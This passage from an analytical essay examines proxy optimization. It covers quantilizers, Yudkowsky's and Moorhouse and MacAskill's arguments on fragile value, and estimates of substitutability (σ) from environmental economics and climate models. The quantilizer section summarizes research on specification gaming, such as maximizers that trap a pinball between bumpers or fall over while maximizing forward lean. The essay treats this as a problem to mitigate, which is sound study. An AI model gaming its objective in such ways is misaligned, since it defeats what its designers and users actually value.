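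Marklund and colleagues also prove that the right limit on capability both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues, however, that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimization turns harmful, and that optimization therefore needs a limit. For the website, that point comes when the proxy reaches 10, but the designers could work this out only if they knew the levels of the two components they don't measure.

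A *quantilizer*, which Cross and colleagues also suggest, doesn't require knowing that point. Jessica Taylor proposed it while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks the actions by the proxy and picks one at random from, say, the top 10% instead of taking the best.

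A 10% quantilizer draws from a tenth of the base distribution, so it takes any given action at most ten times as often as the base distribution would. The expected harm that the proxy doesn't count is therefore also at most ten times as high. If people would do something disastrous once in a million times, the quantilizer would do it at most once in 100,000. For a 1% quantilizer, the limit is 100 times.

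How well this protects an omitted component depends on the base distribution. Suppose the city's proxy counts only roads, but the true value is the geometric mean of roads and clinics. A road costs 1, a clinic costs 2, and the budget is 100, so the highest possible true value is 35.4. The table compares a base distribution in which every division of the budget is equally likely with one in which people always build 20 to 30 clinics.

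| How the city chooses | Average true value, any division | Average true value, 20 to 30 clinics |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the base distribution | 27.8 | 35.1 |
| Top 10% by roads | 14.5 | 34.8 |
| Top 1% by roads | 4.7 | 34.7 |
| Most roads in the base distribution | 0 | 34.6 |

With the first distribution, quantilizing only slows the loss of the clinics, and choosing at random would be better. With the second, the clinics are safe even though the proxy ignores them, because people already build enough of them. But the quantilizer can't do anything people would never do, so it would also miss a useful new way of building roads.

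MIRI also says that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition is a problem partly because a 10% quantilizer can be up to ten times as likely as people to take a harmful action at each step. Over six separate choices, it could carry out a harmful sequence up to a million times as often as people would.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) adds that quantilization's guarantee holds only if human demonstrations do reasonably well, on average, on whatever the proxy omits, and the omitted part has an upper limit. Without that limit, a few wonderful actions could offset many terrible ones in the average, and the quantilizer might select only from the terrible ones.

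Carey also compared quantilizers with programs that imitate all the human demonstrations and programs that maximize the proxy, running each method five times per task.

| Task | Proxy | What the maximizer did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at 1%, otherwise about the same |
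| Video Pinball | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

Quantilizers achieved more true reward than the maximizer in all three tasks. But plain imitation did better than quantilizing in two of them, including Video Pinball, the only task in which the guarantee applied. So most of the protection seems to have come from staying close to what people do. Ranking their actions by the proxy clearly helped only in Hopper.

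## Whether the things people value can replace one another

If a website's designers leave two of its four equally valuable components out of the proxy, the optimizer ends with 71% of the possible value when the components are perfect substitutes, and with none of it when the true value is the product of the components. Designers can choose how substitutable the components are (σ) in the proxy, but they have to estimate σ for the true value from moral argument or from evidence about what people want.

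### One missing value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the best-known case that some human values are essential in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless goals inherited in detail from human values shape it. The argument has three main premises:

- People value many different things, including novelty, real friendship and conscious experience.
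- Some of these are essential, so losing just one would make the future worthless, however much of the rest it contained.
- A powerful mind won't come to value these things by itself if its goals leave them out.

When the things people value compete for resources, a strong optimizer drives any that its objective omits to their lowest levels, so leaving out one essential value would be enough to ruin the future.

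Yudkowsky supports the premise about essential values with three imagined minds, each of which has nearly all human values. One lacks only boredom, and it replays a single, highly optimized experience until the end of time. Another cares about the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not about whether it has really done so. The last makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. (Yudkowsky is unsure whether such a mind is possible.)

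He also rejects the idea that any intelligent mind would come to dislike repetition. A mind that maximizes expected utility explores as long as it expects to find something better, then keeps choosing the best option it has found. He considers the human desire for novelty for its own sake a particular product of evolution.

The boredom example is weaker evidence for essential components than it looks, because a mind that repeats one experience forever gives up every other kind of experience, not just one component. Suppose n kinds of experience are equally good and need equal resources. For σ above 1, the CES score for repeating one kind is (1/n)^(1/(σ−1)) times the score for an even mix. With 1,000 kinds, repetition scores 0.1% as much as the even mix at σ = 2 and 10% as much at σ = 4. Endless repetition can therefore be nearly worthless even if no single kind of experience is essential.

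The other two examples fit the idea of an essential component better. But they compare a normal amount of something with none, so they don't show how fast value falls in between. They are enough for judging an optimizer whose goals omit consciousness, but little help in judging one that gives consciousness too little weight.

Yudkowsky adds that "not every single blow will shatter all value", so he thinks some components are essential and others aren't. Similarly, in the conditional reward for language models, correctness is essential but brevity isn't.

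In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, he makes a milder claim. He lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the top three human qualities and writes that losing any one of them would lose most of the future's expected value. If these were three equal components of a CES score, losing one would remove more than half the value whenever σ was below about 2.4, so the claim is compatible with the components being fairly good substitutes.

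### The future as a product

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill make a related argument in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). They ask how close humanity would come to achieving its potential if it survived but nobody made a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcomes.

They measure value by comparing gambles. Extinction is worth 0, and the best feasible future, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, is worth 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the two. They call any future worth more than 0.5 "mostly great".

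Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy, free people live in peace on a restored Earth and elsewhere. They argue that even this future could lose most of its potential value through a single mistake, such as being far too small, treating digital minds badly, or relying on a wrong theory of well-being. If well-being requires friendship and achievement, a future full of blissful machines has almost no value. But a future of friendship and achievement wastes most of its resources if only pleasant experience matters. People living with such a mistake might be content, so nothing would prompt them to correct it.

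They suggest that value is roughly the product of many such factors. In their toy model, the factors are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5 however many there are, but with five factors the average product is only 0.03, and three-quarters of futures score below 0.034. One low factor is enough to make the whole product low. In their example, six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78 but have a product of 0.02.

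The next table compares their product with other ways of combining the same five random factors.

| Score | Best feasible future (99.99th percentile) | Share of futures worth at least half as much |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.92 | 62% |
| Geometric mean | 0.91 | 35% |
| Minimum | 0.84 | 6.5% |
| Product | 0.64 | 0.6% |

The product and the geometric mean rank all futures in the same order, and σ is 1 for both. Yet mostly great futures are more than 50 times as common under the geometric mean, because doubling all five factors doubles the geometric mean but multiplies the product by 32. Even the minimum, which allows no substitution, produces ten times as many mostly great futures as the product. In this model, mostly great futures are rare mainly because value rises steeply when all the factors improve together, and only partly because the factors are complements.

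That steepness determines which gambles are worth taking. Suppose every factor is at 70% of its maximum. Under the product, this future is worth 26% of the best feasible one, so anyone who accepts the product should trade it for a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. Under the geometric mean, the chance of the best future would have to be at least about 77% to justify the trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious when they define value by such gambles, but they think the intuition is probably mistaken.

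They support the product with two analogies. The first is that wealth is distributed as if several contributing factors were multiplied together. The second is that a life that goes well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression may be much closer to an average life than to the best ones. Wealth is mostly a means to other things, so it is weak evidence about what is ultimately valuable. The second analogy is better evidence of complementarity, but few people would call such a life worthless.

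### Relaxing the assumptions

The model also assumes that the factors are independent, that more of each always helps, and that any of them can fall to zero. Each assumption makes great futures rarer. The table still uses the product of five factors but relaxes these assumptions.

| Assumption | Share of futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|
| Moorhouse and MacAskill's model | 0.6% |
| No factor can fall below 0.5 | 8% |
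| All factors rise and fall together | 13% |
| Each factor counts fully once it reaches 0.5 | 17% |
| Factors rise and fall together and count fully from 0.5 | 56% |

Some correlation seems likely, because a society that reasons well about digital minds would probably also reason well about population size. The correlation could be stronger if people deliberately aimed at the best outcome. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) makes this point with the example of aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but such machines are common because engineers design them to fly.

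It is harder to judge whether value levels off once people have enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that people tend to think their lives would be nearly ideal if they had one more thing, and raise their standards after getting it. They suspect a society that reached an apparent utopia would do the same. But raised standards don't show that the earlier ones were wrong, since people can also raise them because they have stopped appreciating what they have.

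Whether the things people value can replace one another affects which risks matter most. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that the average surviving future is worth 10% of the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk to survival would then increase expected value by 2% of the best feasible value, while making every surviving future as good as possible would increase it by 72%, or 36 times as much. If the average surviving future were worth 60%, the second gain would be less than three times the first.

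### Easygoing and fussy views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view *fussy* if it implies that mostly great futures are very unlikely (below 1%, for instance) without special effort. The more likely such futures are on a given view, the more *easygoing* it is. They argue that views that simply add up value are usually fussy, even though they might seem easygoing because a gain in one place can make up for a loss in another.

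Under total utilitarianism, value is the sum of the well-being of everyone who ever lives, so happiness in one galaxy is a perfect substitute for happiness in another. Humanity could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal civilization that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

Using every galaxy wouldn't be enough either, because some uses of resources probably create far more value than others. If the best use creates 1,000 times as much value per unit of resources as an ordinary use, a civilization that devotes 10% of its resources to the best use and the rest to ordinary uses creates about 10% of the value it could.

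On such a view, an optimizer makes no mistake by abandoning everything except the most efficient source of value. Armstrong made the same argument about linear rewards. The view can still treat other quantities as complements, such as the number of lives and their average well-being. Total well-being is the product of the two, so a vast population with almost no well-being per life adds little.

Other views place an upper limit on value. If the limit applies to the universe as a whole, the view is linear in practice, because human actions affect only a tiny part of the total and a curve looks straight over such a short stretch. If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends on how the view combines good and bad things.

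Suppose one star system's worth of good things gets humanity more than halfway to the upper limit on value, and one star system's worth of suffering does equal harm. Humanity then settles 10^22 star systems, one of which contains only suffering. If the view caps the value of the good things and then subtracts the harm, the total is below half the limit, and no further good can raise it above that level. The same happens with transforms that cap gains but not losses. If the view subtracts bad from good before applying the cap, the one bad star system hardly matters.

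This last kind of view is easygoing, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible. It implies that if good elsewhere exactly balanced a million galaxies of suffering, adding one utopian star system would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. They conclude that most plausible moral views are fussy. But a view can be fussy at any σ, so their conclusion doesn't show that the things people value are complements.

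### Weak and strong sustainability

Environmental economists similarly ask whether machines, buildings and other manufactured goods can make up for the loss of forests and species. *Weak sustainability* assumes that they can, so a society is sustainable as long as its total capital doesn't shrink. *Strong sustainability* requires society to maintain natural capital separately, which in effect sets a minimum level for it.

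The measure in *Global Trends and Heterogeneity in Modified Adjusted Net Savings* (2026) follows the weak version. It takes a country's savings and subtracts the wear on buildings and machines, the depletion of energy, minerals and forests, and the damage from carbon dioxide. A country can therefore offset the loss of $1 billion worth of forest by saving another $1 billion. According to the paper, the measure is useful for monitoring an economy but should not be treated as a comprehensive measure of ecological sustainability.

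*Bringing the economics of biodiversity into policy and decision-making* (2026) describes a compromise in which the permitted substitutes depend on what is lost. A developer who clears woodland might have to create woodland elsewhere, and one who harms a threatened species might have to help the same species. A developer who harms an abundant species might be allowed to help a threatened one instead. In CES terms, this is one aggregator nested inside another, with a low σ between some parts of nature and a higher σ between others.

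Economists had already studied σ for exhaustible resources. In 1974, Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal analyzed how fast an economy should use up such a resource. The long-run prospects in their model depend on how well capital can replace the resource, and specifically on whether σ is above or below 1, as in Groth's example of oil. But σ may not be constant. *An Even Sterner Review* (Sterner and Persson, 2008) cites a 1979 work by Dasgupta and Heal for the point that σ becomes very small as an input approaches a physical minimum.

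### What a lower elasticity does to climate policy

Standard climate models treat environmental damage as a loss of ordinary consumption, so enough extra consumption can always make up for it. Sterner and Persson changed this in DICE, a model that weighs the costs of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. They assumed that people get 10% of their utility from environmental goods and that σ between these and other goods is 0.5.

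| Version of the model | CO2 in 2100 (parts per million) | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| High discount rate, perfect substitutes | over 600 | eventually more than 3.5 °C |
| Low discount rate, perfect substitutes | just under 450 | about 2 °C |
| High discount rate, σ = 0.5 | about 450 | slightly over 2 °C at its peak |

Economists had argued for years about the discount rate, which determines how much future damage counts today. In this model, lowering σ had about as large an effect as switching from a high discount rate to a low one. When Sterner and Persson set σ to 1, the effect almost disappeared. At σ = 1, environmental goods keep a constant share of total value as they become scarce, while at σ = 0.5 their share grows. The result also depends on how much people value the environment today. Raising its initial share of utility from 10% to 20% lowered the concentration in 2100 to 400 parts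 per million.

Sterner and Persson use food to explain why the share grows. They cite an estimate that agriculture accounts for 24% of the world economy, so losing 1% of agriculture might lower total output by 0.24%. Losing half would lower total output by much more than 12%, because food prices would soar. If σ between food and everything else were 0.5, losing half the food would lower the CES score by 19%, and losing 90% would lower it by 68%.

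They acknowledge that σ is hard to estimate for such broad categories. They also warn against averaging σ across goods, because the goods with the lowest σ make up a growing share of total value as they become scarce.

### Estimates from surveys and experiments

Economists can estimate σ by comparing what richer and poorer people would pay for the same environmental improvement. For a CES score, the amount of market goods that makes up for losing one unit of nature is proportional to (market goods / nature)^(1/σ). So if two people have the same access to nature and one has a 1% higher income, the richer person should be willing to pay 1/σ percent more.

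*Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay* (Drupp, Turk and colleagues, 2025) combines 735 estimates from 396 survey-based studies. In the combined data, willingness to pay for nature rises by about 0.6% when income rises by 1%, which implies that nature and market goods are moderate substitutes. The table adds some of the paper's narrower estimates and the results of two other papers.

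| Evidence | 1/σ | σ |
|---|---|---|
| All ecosystem services | 0.59 | 1.7 (95% interval 1.4 to 2.2) |
| Water purification and waste treatment | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| Spiritual and religious values | 0.87 | 1.1 |
| Lowest-income quarter of the estimates | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| Highest-income quarter of the estimates | 1.91 | 0.5 |
| Earlier draft of the same study | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Direct experiment, median person | 2.5 | 0.4 |

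The earlier draft, *Limited Substitutability, Relative Price Changes and the Uplifting of Public Natural Capital* (2024), used 861 estimates. The result changed from 1.25 to 1.7 between versions of the study, which shows how much it depends on the choice of data and analysis. The estimate for the highest-income quarter is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.54.

The experiment in *Heterogeneous complementarity preferences and the value of nature* (Drupp, Meya and colleagues, 2026) measured each person's σ directly by asking them to choose between market goods and services that forests provide, with real consequences for some of the choices. An earlier version, *Heterogeneous Substitutability Preferences*, reports estimates for almost 1,500 people, most of whom treated market goods and forest services as complements.

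The survey average and the experiment's estimate are therefore on opposite sides of 1, the threshold that determines whether spending on nature shrinks or grows as market goods become cheaper. Surveys may overestimate σ. Drupp and colleagues mention a concern that respondents anchor on amounts suggested by the questionnaire, which would make rich and poor people's answers too similar. The estimates also differ in scope, since the surveys include air quality, water and wildlife, while the experiment covered only forests.

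A single σ can also mislead because people differ. Suppose two people would each pay $1 for a unit of nature today, but σ is 2 for one and 0.5 for the other. If market goods became 100 times as plentiful relative to nature, the first would pay $10 and the second $10,000, an average of $5,005. Using the average of their 1/σ values for both people would give only $316.

The exact value of σ matters for public accounts too. In a 2021 report, the World Bank valued the benefits of forests other than timber over 100 years, assuming that the value of a hectare stays constant. But incomes are growing and forests are shrinking, so Drupp and colleagues calculate from their estimate for forests, which implies a σ of about 1.5, that the Bank should raise its figure by 40%, with an interval of 20% to 65%. The increase would be 72% at σ = 1 and about 280% at σ = 0.5.

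### Why small changes reveal little about extremes

The surveys mostly concern small local projects. When a study asked about several levels of improvement, Drupp and colleagues used the one closest to current conditions, because that is what respondents know best. But different values of σ give almost the same scores near the present mix of goods. With equal weights, they differ as follows:

| Levels of the two components | Score at σ = 2 | Score at σ = 0.5 |
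|---|---|---|
| (50, 50) | 50 | 50 |
| (55, 45) | 49.9 | 49.5 |
| (9,901, 1) | about 2,525 | about 2 |

Someone who judged the first two mixes with an error of 1% could not tell the two scores apart, but at the last mix one score is more than 1,000 times the other.

Researchers therefore have to assume that σ stays constant, but it may not. Drupp and colleagues discuss the possibility that people need some minimum of an ecosystem service, such as clean water. The score then depends on the surplus above that minimum. Suppose the minimum is 20 units and σ between market goods and the surplus is 1.7. With 100 units of the service, losing 1% of it cuts the surplus by 1.25%. With 25 units, a 1% loss cuts the surplus by 5%, and with 21 units, by 21%.

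| Units of the service | Rise in the value of a unit after a 1% loss | σ that would give the same rise without a minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7% | 1.4 |
| 25 | 3.1% | 0.3 |
| 21 | 15% | 0.07 |

Comparing incomes can't reveal this minimum. In this example, a 1% higher income raises willingness to pay by 0.59% whether people have 100 units or 21, so researchers surveying them would estimate a σ of 1.7 in both cases. To detect the minimum, they would have to observe how willingness to pay changes as the service becomes scarcer.

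Drupp and colleagues add that a minimum makes little difference if society manages nature well enough to stay well above it. An optimizer has a reason to do the same only if its score includes the minimum. A plain CES score at σ = 1.7 gives it no reason to treat the 20th unit differently from the 21st.

These studies also measure only what people prefer when they trade nature against market goods. They don't show how well pleasure could replace friendship or novelty, and no survey can sample the minds or societies that Yudkowsky, Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss.

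### The cost of getting σ wrong

Since the evidence leaves σ uncertain, it helps to know which errors in σ lose the most value. Suppose both components have equal weights and cost 1 per unit, and the optimizer splits a budget of 100 evenly between them. A new technique then lowers component 1's cost to 0.01 per unit. The first column gives the σ the optimizer uses, and the last three columns give the true value of its choice.

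| Assumed σ | Choice | True value if σ is really 0.5 | if σ is really 1 | if σ is really 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (9,901, 1) | 2 | 99 | 2,525 |
| 1 | (5,000, 50) | 99 | 500 | 1,513 |
| 0.5 | (909, 91) | 165 | 287 | 394 |

In this example, true value always starts at 50. If σ is really 0.5, an optimizer that assumes it is 2 treats complements as substitutes and lowers true value to 2, losing nearly all of it, when it could have reached 165. If σ is really 2, an optimizer that assumes it is 0.5 treats substitutes as complements. True value still rises to 394, but the optimizer misses most of the possible gain, because it could have reached 2,525.

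The second error does no harm here because (909, 91) has more of both components than (50, 50), which makes it better at any σ. An optimizer that assumes a σ of 1 or less never cuts spending on component 2 when component 1 gets cheaper, so the technique can't leave it with less of either component.

Assuming that the components are complements can still destroy value in other situations. Suppose σ is really 2, the world is already at (9,901, 1), where true value is 2,525, and designers install an optimizer that assumes a σ of 0.5. The optimizer moves the world to (909, 91), and true value falls to 394, because it devotes a lot of resources to component 2, which adds little value.

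Rising costs can have a similar effect. If component 1's cost rises from 1 to 100, some loss is unavoidable. When the true σ is 2, the best choice keeps a true value of 25, but an optimizer that assumes σ is 0.5 spends most of its budget on the expensive component and ends with 4. Treating complements as substitutes is still worse, because it reduces true value to 0.02 when 1.7 was possible.

Estimates of substitutability for nature vary too widely to narrow the choice much. In the example with the falling cost, an optimizer that used the survey average of 1.7 would reduce component 2 from 50 units to 3.8. Values across the survey's 95% interval would leave between 0.4 and about 15 units. With the experiment's median estimate of 0.4, the optimizer would instead increase component 2 to 94 units. If people needed at least 20 units, every value in the survey's interval would leave them with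 too little.

An uncertain designer who wants to maximize average true value can do better by assuming substitutes, even though assuming complements is safer. In this example, assuming a σ of 2 gives a higher average than assuming 0.5 as soon as the designer thinks there is more than a 7% chance that σ is 2 rather than 0.5. Assuming 2 raises true value from 394 to 2,525 if it is right, and this gain is large enough to outweigh a more likely fall from 165 to 2 if it is wrong.

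That calculation assumes that a point of value matters equally whichever σ is correct. If the designer instead measures each result as a fraction of the best possible value for the true σ, assuming σ = 2 is better than assuming σ = 0.5 only when the probability that σ is 2 exceeds 54%. By this measure, the product rule does better than either assumption when the two values are equally likely, because it achieves 60% of the best possible value whether σ is 0.5 or 2.
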